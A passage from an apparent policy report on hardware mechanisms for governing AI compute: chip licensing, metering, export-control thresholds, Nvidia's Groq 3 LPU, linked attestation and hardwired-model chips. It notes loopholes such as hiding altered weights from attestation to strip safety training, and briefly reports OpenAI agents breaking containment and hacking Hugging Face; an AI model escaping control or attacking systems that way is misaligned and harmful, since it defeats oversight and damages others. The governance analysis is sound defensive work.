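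Operating the system would be much harder. If a million H100s each had 10,000 blocks, and every block needed a new licence daily, the issuer would have to sign about 116,000 licences a second. A billion phones with 2,400 blocks each would need about 28 million a second. A phone that restarted without a signal would have an allowance of zero. Designers would also have to decide which functions the blocks control. A phone can run a model on its AI accelerator, its graphics processor or its main processor, so if only the accelerator had blocks, the owner could use the other two. If all three had blocks, the whole phone, including emergency calls, would stop working when a licence ran out.

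### A guarantee processor around the chip

In the FlexHEG design, the second processor inside the tamper-proof enclosure, called the guarantee processor, would meter computation. It could calculate the amount from the instructions sent to the AI chip. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the standard method, for example, takes about 2 billion operations. The processor would then sign a record of the total. A large training run involves thousands of chips that pass results to one another, so the design includes a way to avoid counting the same work twice. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors can trigger a response that deletes the processor's secrets or blows tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

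*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that the guarantee processor might do more than count. It might also save snapshots of the chip's memory, or compare the memory's contents with the job that the owner has declared. The comparison is potentially the most useful feature for inference, because it could show whether the chip was running an approved model. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. If so, the mechanism could be used before owners replace those chips.

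Ansari finds this design easier to protect physically than scattered blocks, but it has a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip. The slowdown would probably matter less for inference on a single chip than for training, because once the weights are in the chip's memory, little except prompts and answers has to cross the boundary. Even 7,000 tokens a second is only tens of kilobytes per second. The enclosure suits servers that technicians rarely open, but it would be awkward in phones and laptops, which have little spare room and which repair shops open every day.

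### Counters that GPUs already have

The cheapest way to meter computation is to adapt the performance counters in existing GPUs. The H100's counters cover operations, instructions, memory traffic, traffic on its links to other chips and power use, according to the RAND researchers whom Ansari cites. Firmware could read these counters every hour and add the totals to a signed attestation report. RAND also suggested extra logic that would set a counter's maximum based on the owner's licence.

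An owner who wants a lower reading could try to reach these debugging counters through the firmware. Ansari would use them for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and would keep guarantee processors for international agreements. The counters may not add much to domestic regulation, however, because cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic to bill customers and detect fraud, and a regulator could start with those records.

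### Offline licensing

RAND has proposed offline licensing, which would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. The chip would need no network connection, so its owner could load each new licence from a memory stick.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, argued that firmware could enforce computation licences on existing chips within a year if the chips had three common security features. The chip must verify its firmware, so that the owner cannot load a version without the licence check. It must prevent the owner from reinstalling older firmware, because versions from before the licence check also have valid signatures. It also needs secure memory that survives a power cut, to record which licences the owner has already used. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three.

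Petrie acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version, but expected them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The later design, with thousands of blocks, is meant to remove that single point of failure. The firmware version also would not restrict chips that smugglers already have, because they would not install the update. It would work best on new chips, with the licence check installed before sale.

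Ansari reports that RAND compared offline licensing to Intel On Demand, under which Intel sells server processors with some features locked until the customer pays for them. Intel's customers can buy a licence whenever they like, though, whereas a government might refuse to issue one. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative because many countries would not accept a foreign power's control over their chips. The Chip Security Act's bar on mandatory kill switches could be another obstacle. Under Petrie's 2024 proposal, a manufacturer might, in exchange for adopting licensing, be allowed to sell to customers whom export controls now exclude.

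### How soon the hardware could exist

In April 2026, Ansari rated proposals as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Ansari rated on-chip metering, hardware off-switches and FlexHEG's signed records as requiring R&D. Joint control, in which several governments must sign before a training run can start, got the lowest grade, speculative. Ansari rated licensing based on figures that developers report to a regulator themselves as currently deployable.

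CNAS estimated that development would take 18 months to four years. If the new chips then need another four years to spread, a mechanism that a firm started developing in January 2027 would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Retrofitted enclosures or new firmware might arrive sooner, but with weaker security or gaps in coverage.

### What a count of operations reveals about inference

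Suppose that one of these meters worked perfectly. Nvidia's H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. It has 141 gigabytes, which deliver 4.8 trillion bytes a second, and its peak speed is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, takes up 70 gigabytes if it has 70 billion parameters at eight bits each. Producing one token for one user means reading all 70 gigabytes and performing about 140 billion operations. Memory therefore sets the speed limit:

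4,800 GB per second ÷ 70 GB per token ≈ 69 tokens per second

69 tokens per second × 140 billion operations ≈ 9.6 trillion operations per second

That is about 0.5% of the H200's arithmetic capacity. Serving many users together raises that share, although the chip must then read every user's key-value cache as well. Patel and Singh's figure of 43 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens implies about a third of a gigabyte for each user with 1,000 tokens of text. The upper limits are then:

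| Users served together | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of arithmetic capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 GB | 68 | 68 | 0.5% |
| 32 | 81 GB | 59 | 1,900 | 13% |
| 200 | 137 GB | 35 | 7,000 | 50% |

A token takes about 140 billion operations in every row, so for a known dense model the meter gives a fair estimate of how many tokens the chip has processed, but not of how fully the chip is in use. Under a limit that deducts one unit of allowance per operation, a licence for one day at full speed would last about 206 days with a single user, provided the machine stayed on. RAND's 1% penalty could also fail, because 1% of the H200's arithmetic is still enough for about 141 tokens a second, twice what its memory can deliver. A single user would notice no difference unless the penalty also slowed the memory. Designers could avoid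 both problems by placing some blocks where the blocks control memory access. Petrie already suggests putting blocks in the logic layers of HBM stacks to make them harder to reach.

A regulator cannot convert operations into tokens without knowing the model. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, which takes about 74 billion operations. The meter would count about half as many operations for a token from DeepSeek-V3 as for one from a much smaller, dense 70-billion-parameter model.

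### Why a training cap can miss harmful inference

A cap meant to stop a large training run has to be very high by the standards of inference. The dense model above could generate about 700 trillion tokens with 10^26 operations. Suppose a criminal group uses it to search for security holes and needs a billion tokens, the equivalent of several thousand novels. Generating them takes about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly a millionth of 10^26. One H200 running 200 conversations at a time could finish in 40 hours.

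Some proposals deliberately leave inference unrestricted. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of prompts and answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. They also want early work on chips that can only perform inference. Leaving inference unrestricted is sensible if the danger lies in creating new models, but it offers no protection against someone who already has a dangerous model.

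In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident showed that models can do serious damage while they are running, whatever limits apply to training. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold of SB 53, its AI safety law.

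Exempting inference from a meter would also create a loophole for training. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model generates many attempted answers, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts is ordinary decode, so a meter that ignored decode would miss much of this stage. A developer could also describe the same work as serving customers.

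Other tools apply directly to inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis. He judged them ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capabilities, and found none adequate against a state running its own models.

### Tokens, bytes and chip-hours

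Regulators could count something other than operations. The table below gives the cost of a million tokens from the same model on the same H200, first for one user at a time and then for 200 together:

| Unit | One user | 200 users together |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 million | 1 million |
| Operations | 1.4 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| Data read from memory | 70,000 terabytes | 690 terabytes |
| Chip-hours | 4.1 | 0.04 |

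Tokens are the natural unit for commercial services, which bill customers by the token. But the chip itself only does arithmetic, and software has to identify where one token ends and the next begins. An owner who controls that software can report any total. A token count also gives a token from a small phone model the same weight as one from the largest model in a data centre.

Counting bytes would catch decode that barely registers on an operations meter. But it would record about 100 times as much use per token for someone running a model alone as for a service with 200 users, which is the opposite of what regulators need if they care most about large operators. A byte count works better alongside an operations count. Many bytes and few operations suggest decode for a small number of users, while a high ratio of operations to bytes suggests training, prefill or a busy service.

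Chip-hours are the easiest to verify, because they require only a clock and a count of the chips. They measure the most a chip could have done, so they set an upper limit on every kind of use. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of "compute accounting" based on them. A data centre keeps a register of its jobs, a verifier reruns some of them to check the register, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. At a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes an H100 about 70 million chip-hours, so an inspector can tolerate fairly large gaps. The criminal group's billion tokens take only 40 chip-hours, and no audit of a large data centre could account for its time that closely.

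### Does computation track risk?

The case for using computation as a proxy for risk comes from the history of large models. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computation behind the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year for a decade, and that each generation of GPT models used roughly 100 times as much as the last. They credit a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and others with describing mathematically how a model's performance improves predictably with more computation, data and parameters. Computation is also practical to regulate because it needs physical machines, which are easier to find and count than algorithms.

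Figures from Anthropic, where Kaplan is now chief science officer, are some of the best evidence against a fixed threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations. Some of these models set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Had the 2023 US order still been in force, its threshold of 10^26 would have missed all the models trained below it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is lower, but Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26, on the grounds that frontier training keeps getting bigger. That change could have removed most of the year's Claude models from the category that carries extra duties.

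Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms. Reinforcement learning also contributes. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Developers can also stay below a threshold by training a small model and adding parameters afterwards. Ansari lists this among several loopholes.

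*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying computation, because small unmonitored clusters might soon be enough for dangerous work. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's statement covers most models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that improvements in 2026 cut the number needed for a model of that level to about 10^26.

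Even if Nesov is right, the timetable for new hardware is a serious problem. On-chip meters could be widespread by mid-2032 at the earliest. If the compute needed to train a model as capable as Fable 5 fell threefold every year, about 20 H100s could by then train one in a year. If it only halved every year, about 175 could. These figures extrapolate from one person's guess, but even with much slower progress, a threshold of 10^26 would be far too high after several years.

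The best reply in defence of regulating computation is that the available hardware limits how many copies of a model can run at once, whatever it took to train. An H200 has room for six AI agents that use the 70-billion-parameter model and each keep 32,000 tokens of text in memory, so 10,000 H200s could run about 60,000. If the 450,000 chips that smugglers reportedly took into China all matched the H200, they could run 2.7 million. Automating a large research programme or attacking thousands of companies at once requires hardware on that sort of scale, and better algorithms make each chip more valuable without removing the limit. Kaplan himself still describes computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

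*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the total computation that a company spends on improving its models, whichever models it trains. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they divide their computation among different activities. A meter on the chip could help check a company's total computation. Working out how much went to research and how much to serving customers would still depend on company records, because the same chip may do both on the same day.

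For this purpose, chip-hours and memory are better measures than operations. When the H200 runs six agents, its memory is nearly full but its arithmetic units are only about 2% busy, so an operations meter would show it as almost idle. A limit on total capacity also does not restrict small groups, since 600 such agents need only 100 H200s, or 13 servers, and that may be enough for a serious cyberattack. Each personal device contributes so little that a regulator concerned with the total could ignore it, but might not be able to ignore a company that controlled millions of them.

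## Nvidia's Groq 3 and other chips built only for inference

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit) keeps a model's parameters in on-chip SRAM, which it can read far faster than a GPU reads its HBM. This removes most of the wait for memory that slows GPUs during decode. Nvidia sells the LPU to speed up decode and still recommends GPUs for training, so the LPU is a good test of rules and mechanisms written with training GPUs in mind.

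### The chip and its rack

The chip's design comes from a start-up called Groq. In December 2025, Nvidia paid a reported $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired its founder and its president (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). Samsung makes the chip (More Than Moore, 2026, *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*). Nvidia announced it in March 2026 and had it in full production by August, with the neocloud Nebius as the first customer.

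Each LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM, which delivers 150 trillion bytes a second, and performs about 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. An H200 performs more operations, about 2 quadrillion a second, but its memory delivers only 4.8 trillion bytes a second. To keep its arithmetic units busy, an H200 must perform about 412 operations with every byte it reads, while an LPU needs to perform only 8. During decode with 8-bit parameters, a chip performs two operations per byte it reads for each user in the batch. A single user can therefore occupy up to a quarter of an LPU's arithmetic capacity, compared with 0.5% for an H200.

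The drawback is capacity, since a 70-billion-parameter model at eight bits fits on one H200 but fills 140 LPUs. Nvidia sells the LPU in a rack called the Groq 3 LPX, which has 256 chips in 32 trays of eight and 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total. The rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, which is much slower. Even if only one of the 140 chips read its memory at a time, they would read the whole model in about half a millisecond. That would give one user about 2,100 tokens a second, compared with 69 on the H200. Wheatley reports that in a test, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open-weight model, with 100,000 tokens in its context.

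LPUs are easier to police because running a large model takes so many of them. A single smuggled H200 can run the 70-billion-parameter model, but a tray of eight LPUs has only 4 gigabytes of SRAM, about enough for the weights of Llama 3 8B at four bits each and nothing else. The tray could fetch a larger model from DRAM, but it would lose the speed that makes LPUs worth smuggling. The chips are therefore valuable mainly by the rack, and an inspector can find and count liquid-cooled racks more easily than loose cards.

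Cost and memory limit the LPU to inference. Its circuits can do the multiplication and addition that training requires, but training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips must also store the pending changes to each parameter and some history of past changes. A model with 70 billion parameters would need 1.1 terabytes, the memory of nine LPX racks, plus room for intermediate results. GPUs would be far better value for training. LPUs are more useful for generating the answers a model attempts during reinforcement learning.

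### How two kinds of chip produce one answer

A language model has many layers, each with two main parts. The attention part uses the key-value cache to find earlier tokens that matter to the next one. The feed-forward part then transforms the result with a large block of weights. In a mixture of experts, the "experts" are alternative feed-forward blocks. GPUs have the large memory that attention needs for the cache, while the feed-forward part benefits most from fast access to weights.

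Nvidia divides the work accordingly, with each LPX rack working alongside a rack of Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell:

1. The GPUs carry out prefill and store the key-value cache.
2. For the next token, the GPUs compute attention in the first layer and send the result to the LPUs.
3. The LPUs apply that layer's feed-forward weights and send their result back.
4. The chips repeat this exchange for every layer, and then start on the following token.

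Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each token would involve 160 crossings between the two kinds of chip. Each crossing carries 8,192 two-byte numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, for a total of 2.6 megabytes per token. The feed-forward blocks hold about 56 billion of the 70 billion parameters, so most of the model would sit on the LPUs.

Nvidia also describes a looser arrangement called speculative decoding, in which the LPUs run a small model that guesses several tokens ahead and the GPUs run the large model to check all the guesses together. Here the racks exchange only the draft tokens, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a report on Nvidia's talk at the Hot Chips conference.

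### The legal test for a controlled chip

US export rules decide which chips need a licence mainly by their arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the two measures now in use:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

Performance density = TPP ÷ (area of the chip in square millimetres)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step is one multiplication and one addition. Manufacturers' figures usually count both, so the LPU's TPP is 1,200 × 8, or 9,600. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely by using shorter numbers. Nvidia plans a successor, the LP35, that can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. If it performed twice as many operations at half the bit length, its TPP would still be 9,600.

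Performance density closes a loophole. With a limit on TPP alone, a designer could divide one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit, and sell them together. A small chip with a lot of arithmetic has a high density. The thresholds combine the two measures:

| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
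| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

Chips in either category need a licence for export to China. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. The LPU's TPP is twice that, so it falls into the stricter category whatever its area.

Nvidia's H20 is weak by these measures but strong at inference. Nvidia designed it for China after the 2023 rules. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 line. Its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 line. Its TPP is 15% of the H100's, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and its memory is faster. Somala writes in *Ban the H20* that the H20 produces up to 20% more tokens a second than the H100, and that the delay between tokens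 is 25% shorter when it serves few users at once. Somala also cites an estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. This closed the gap only for Nvidia and left the general thresholds unchanged. The government later allowed H20 sales again.

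A designer could exploit the same gap more fully with SRAM. A chip with the LPU's memory but a sixth of its arithmetic, or 199 trillion operations a second, would have a TPP of 1,592, which is outside both categories at any density. For one user, at two operations per byte, it could still use about 100 of its 150 trillion bytes a second of memory bandwidth. It would therefore decode at about two-thirds of the full LPU's speed, and it would need no licence under the general thresholds. Nvidia has announced no such product, but the H20 shows that it can design a chip very close to a threshold.

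### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy on exporting some chips above the licensing line to China, which had been to refuse licences by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names the H200 as an example.

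| Chip | TPP | Memory that holds the weights | Speed of that memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 80 GB of HBM | 3,400 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,400 | 96 GB of HBM | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB of HBM | 4,800 GB/s |
| Groq 3 LPU | 9,600 | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 150,000 GB/s |

The bandwidth limit accounts for memory, which TPP ignores, and is a reasonable guide to decode speed on a GPU. But the rule's notes define memory bandwidth as the bandwidth between the chip and DRAM, which includes HBM and the graphics memory on gaming cards but not SRAM. The LPU's SRAM bandwidth of 150,000 gigabytes a second, 23 times the limit, therefore does not count. An LPU can also reach the DRAM in its tray, but all its links to other chips together carry only 2,500 gigabytes a second, so the LPU would still be under the limit even if the Bureau counted every link as a connection to DRAM.

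Adding SRAM bandwidth to the total would not fix the rule well, because GPUs and many ordinary processors also have small amounts of very fast SRAM. The relevant measure is how quickly a group of chips can read a whole model. The rule already requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from every shipment and confirm the chip's TPP and DRAM bandwidth. The same laboratory could load a standard model onto as many chips as needed and time its answers.

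Meeting both limits only gets an application considered on its merits. The exporter must also show that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, and that the Chinese buyer screens remote users of the chips. For each product, the total TPP the exporter sends to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. That cap is tight for a product as new as the LPX. If 100 racks had been shipped to American data centres, at most 50 could go to China.

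The LPU also might not qualify. The rule's summary limits the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out on 15 January 2026. Nvidia announced the LPU two months later, but the amendments to the regulations contain no cutoff date. The Bureau could cite the summary against an exporter who relies on the amendments, but officials decide each case anyway. In November, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a report that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official, had pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

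A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The guide lists no change to the January limits. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to 758 H200s or 1,250 LPUs, which is just under five racks of LPUs. Together, the LPUs can read their memory about 50 times as fast as the H200s, but they hold only 625 gigabytes in SRAM, while the H200s hold 107 terabytes. The threshold would still cover the most ambitious uses of LPUs, because a model with a trillion parameters at eight bits each would fill 2,000 of them.

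The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aims, according to its official summary, to prevent certain foreign companies from training advanced models. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, but not language-model inference. A Chinese company that rented six LPX racks abroad only to answer customers' questions would therefore exceed the limit.

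### The reported version for China

In August 2026 The Information reported that Nvidia planned to ship small batches of an LPU to Chinese customers by the end of the year, and that several had already placed orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* summarises the story, which relied on two Nvidia employees who said the LPU used the same silicon as the ordinary Groq 3 because it already complied with US export rules. Nvidia cannot sell Rubin GPUs in China, so it had reportedly rewritten the software that divides the work to let the LPU run alongside processors available there.

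Nvidia called the report incorrect, saying it had no LPU sales in China and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap". Jensen Huang had called a similar story in March "totally false", and Tom's Hardware notes that the August statement is narrower. That statement does not rule out selling the standard chip in China later, and the chip The Information described was physically the standard one.

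If the employees described the plan correctly, "complied" can only mean that the LPU was under the January ceilings, because at 9,600 TPP it still needs a licence. The plan would also show a weakness in controlling chips one at a time, because neither the TPP limit nor the DRAM limit measures how much a chip adds to other chips. An LPU adds most to a processor that has enough arithmetic and memory capacity but slow access to the model's weights, so a Chinese buyer could use a moderate number of LPUs to speed up decode on GPUs it already owns or on domestic chips.

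US export approval may matter less than whether Nvidia and the Chinese government want the sales to happen. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in its third quarter. It has since stopped shipping them despite US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). It was also unclear whether the Chinese government would let companies there receive LPUs.

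### Attesting an answer from two racks

The H100 has a documented root of trust and produces signed reports. Nvidia's technical description and product page for the LPX mention no secure boot, attestation or encryption for the LPU, the processor that controls each tray, or the links between chips. Both documents are about speed, so the omission does not show that the hardware lacks these features. But a regulator would need documentation as detailed as the H100's to rely on them. The confidential computing that Nvidia announced for Vera Rubin covers a rack of GPUs, and the LPX is a separate rack.

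More Than Moore reports that the tray's control processor appears to come from Intel. Server processors often have trusted execution environments, and one could attest to the software that loads a model onto the LPUs. But it could not prove that the connected chips were genuine LPUs running unmodified firmware, which would require a key inside each LPU.

Even if every LPU had such a key, a regulator would still need to link the LPUs' reports to those of the GPUs. Otherwise, an owner could load the approved version of Llama 3 70B, pass a check of the GPUs, and put altered feed-forward weights on the LPUs. The check would then miss four-fifths of the parameters, and altering those would be more than enough to remove the model's safety training. A separate valid report from an LPU would not prevent this, because the owner could get it from an idle rack while a different rack used the altered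 weights.

A linked attestation could prevent both tricks:

1. The verifier sends the same random number to all the GPUs and LPUs that the owner says are running the model.
2. Each chip signs a report that includes this number, its firmware measurements and a hash of the weights it holds.
3. The chips agree on keys to encrypt the traffic between them, and each report names the chips with which its sender shares a key.
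4. The verifier checks that the weights in all the reports add up to the approved model, and that no report names a chip outside the group.

Nvidia puts an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, between the GPU and LPU racks because the two kinds of chip keep time differently. If the FPGA handles unencrypted data, it needs attestation too, and that should cover its current configuration. If the GPUs and LPUs encrypt all data before it reaches the FPGA, the verifier can ignore the FPGA.

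The number of reports is manageable. The feed-forward weights of Llama 3 70B take up 112 LPUs at eight bits, and each tray could combine the reports of its eight chips into one. Delay is the harder problem. Nvidia is aiming for speeds near 1,000 tokens a second for each user, which leaves one millisecond per token. With 160 crossings per token, that allows about 6 microseconds for each crossing and its computation. If encryption added one microsecond to every crossing, it would take 16% of that time. Nvidia sells the LPX on its speed, so customers would probably switch off a feature that slowed it that much unless the rules required it.

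Those short delays do help establish where LPUs are. Light travels less than 2 kilometres in 6 microseconds, so LPUs that share each layer's work with a GPU with so little delay must be on the same site. A location check on the GPU would then cover the LPUs as well, provided a linked attestation showed that they were working together. This check would not help with LPUs that a smuggler had paired with Chinese processors. The Chip Security Act would apply to the LPU because the bill follows the export-control categories. If the LPU turns out to have no key for signing replies, on-site audits would be the obvious way to comply.

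Dividing a model between racks also undermines two of the proposals for limiting training. A FlexHEG guarantee processor would have little to inspect if a single chip ran the whole model, but 2.6 megabytes pass through it for every token when one chip handles attention and another holds the feed-forward weights. Scher and Thiergart proposed slow links between groups of 128 chips, which they intended not to affect inference. An LPX rack has 256 chips on fast links and also needs a fast connection to the GPUs, so their limit would affect inference too.

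### Metering a schedule fixed in advance

A regulator who wants to know how much computation went into an answer has to combine the meters on both kinds of chip. Not counting cache searches, the LPUs would perform about 112 billion of the 140 billion operations for each token in Llama 3 70B, so a meter on the GPUs alone would miss most of the work. With speculative decoding, adding the two totals would overstate the computation behind the answer. If the LPUs draft eight tokens and the GPUs accept five, the meters record the computation for drafting and checking all eight, but the user receives only the five accepted tokens and sometimes one more from the large model. The chips would have to label each record with its job so that a verifier could match drafts with checks.

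The LPU's own share should be easier to count because a compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, schedules its work in advance. The compiler sets when each calculation happens, when data moves and when a chip sends a result to its neighbour. On a GPU, circuits in the chip decide from moment to moment which operation to run next. The LPU has no branching, meaning it never chooses between instructions according to the data, as ServeTheHome explains.

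The number of operations in a compiled program is therefore known before it runs. A meter could record a hash of the program and count its runs instead of monitoring the arithmetic units. If a program applies Llama's feed-forward weights for eight users at once, each run takes about 0.9 trillion operations, and ten million runs take 9 × 10^18. A small counter beside a root of trust could sign this record. The meter would also be more informative than on a GPU, because an LPU can use a good part of its arithmetic capacity during decode even with few users.

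Power use is predictable for the same reason. ServeTheHome reports that the LPX can calculate how much power it will need and request the current from its power supply in advance. An inspector with a power meter on the rack could compare the measured pattern with the one the declared program should produce.

A fixed schedule also makes it easier to audit a job by rerunning it. Computers round off long numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. GPUs often vary the order, so a verifier who reruns a job may not get exactly the same output. An LPU that follows an identical schedule should reproduce its part of the job exactly. Because attention runs on the GPUs, the owner would have to save at least a sample of the data that passed between the racks so that the verifier could rerun the LPU's part separately.

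These advantages have limits. A schedule for eight users performs the same operations when seven of the slots are empty, so the meter measures the chip's work but overstates the number of tokens. Some of the work is also unpredictable, because the choice of expert in a mixture-of-experts model depends on the token, and the GPUs' results don't arrive at perfectly regular times. Nvidia has to fit this work into fixed schedules, probably by reserving time that sometimes goes unused.

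The schedule depends on a model's structure, not on the values of its parameters. A version of Llama 3 70B retrained to help with cyberattacks has the same layers and number of weights as the original, so it would run on the same compiled program, with the same operation count and almost the same power use. Even with an accurate meter, the regulator would need the hash of the weights to tell the two apart.

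### Chips with a built-in model

Some chips, such as the HC1 from the Canadian start-up Taalas, can run only one model. The HC1 runs Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, and does so very fast. Most of the model's weights are built into the chip's physical structure when it is made, whereas an ordinary accelerator reads weights from memory.

For such a chip, a regulator who knows the type of chip also knows the base model, so attestation of the weights adds little. Before the chip is made, its designer could submit the model and the chip's layout to the regulator, who would test the model and confirm that the layout contains it. The foundry that makes the chips would accept the order only if its files matched the approved layout. An inspector could later check a few finished chips by comparing their answers to test questions with those of the approved model, or by opening one and examining its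 wiring.

Limiting the foundry order would also replace much of the metering. A standard silicon wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest practical size, so an order for 1,000 wafers yields at most 60,000 chips. If each chip can produce 10,000 tokens a second, the whole order can produce at most 600 million tokens a second. A regulator could therefore cap total output without putting a counter on the chips or connecting to them.

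Foundries already do related checks under the export rules. They must presume that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval belongs in category 3A090.a, and the November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster. These checks cover the chip's power and purpose and who designed it. Checking the model as well would be a new step, and would work only at foundries that cooperate with the governments concerned.

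The existing thresholds could easily miss a chip of this kind. Running a model with 8 billion parameters at 10,000 tokens a second takes 160 trillion operations a second. With 8-bit numbers, that is a TPP of 1,280, which is below the lowest threshold, even though an H200 would give a single user only about 600 tokens a second from the same model. The legal TPP is based on the chip's theoretical peak, so it could be higher if some circuits sat idle. It is also unclear how the formula should treat a circuit that can multiply only by one fixed number.

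The export rules also do not currently control model weights separately. In January 2025 the government created a category, 4E091, for the weights of some advanced models, as part of a wider rule that it never enforced. The November 2026 rule abolished that category. A company could therefore build a powerful closed model into a low-TPP chip and export it without needing a licence under the chip thresholds or a separate control on weights.

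An owner may also be able to change a built-in model's behaviour after the chip is made. Taalas says the HC1 accepts low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust how a model behaves. Developers commonly use them to specialise a model, but they can also weaken its safety training. The foundry would never see the adapter, because the owner loads it later. A designer could leave out adapter support or have the chip accept only adapters with an approved signature, but checking signatures would again require a root of trust.

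The model is easy to check because it can't be changed after manufacture, but this also means its mistakes can't be corrected. If researchers found a dangerous capability a year later, the chips would keep running the same model, even without a network connection, until they wore out or their owners replaced them.

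## Google's TPUs and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Google mostly runs the AI chips it designs, whereas most proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms assume that one company sells a chip and another runs it. Google keeps most of its TPUs (tensor processing units) in its own data centres and uses them to train and serve its Gemini models. Apple designs both the iPhone and the servers behind Private Cloud Compute, a service that handles AI requests too large for the phone. Attestation works well when one company has such tight control of the hardware, and iPhones rely on it every day. But the company that vouches for the hardware is then the one a regulator would want to check.

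### One generation, two chips

In April 2026 Google announced that the eighth generation of TPUs would come in two versions, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Google had foreseen the growth in demand for inference several years earlier, according to Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, and decided that specialised chips would serve customers better. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives figures for the individual chips:

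| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 quadrillion | about 10 quadrillion |
| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in a full pod | 9,600 | 1,152 |

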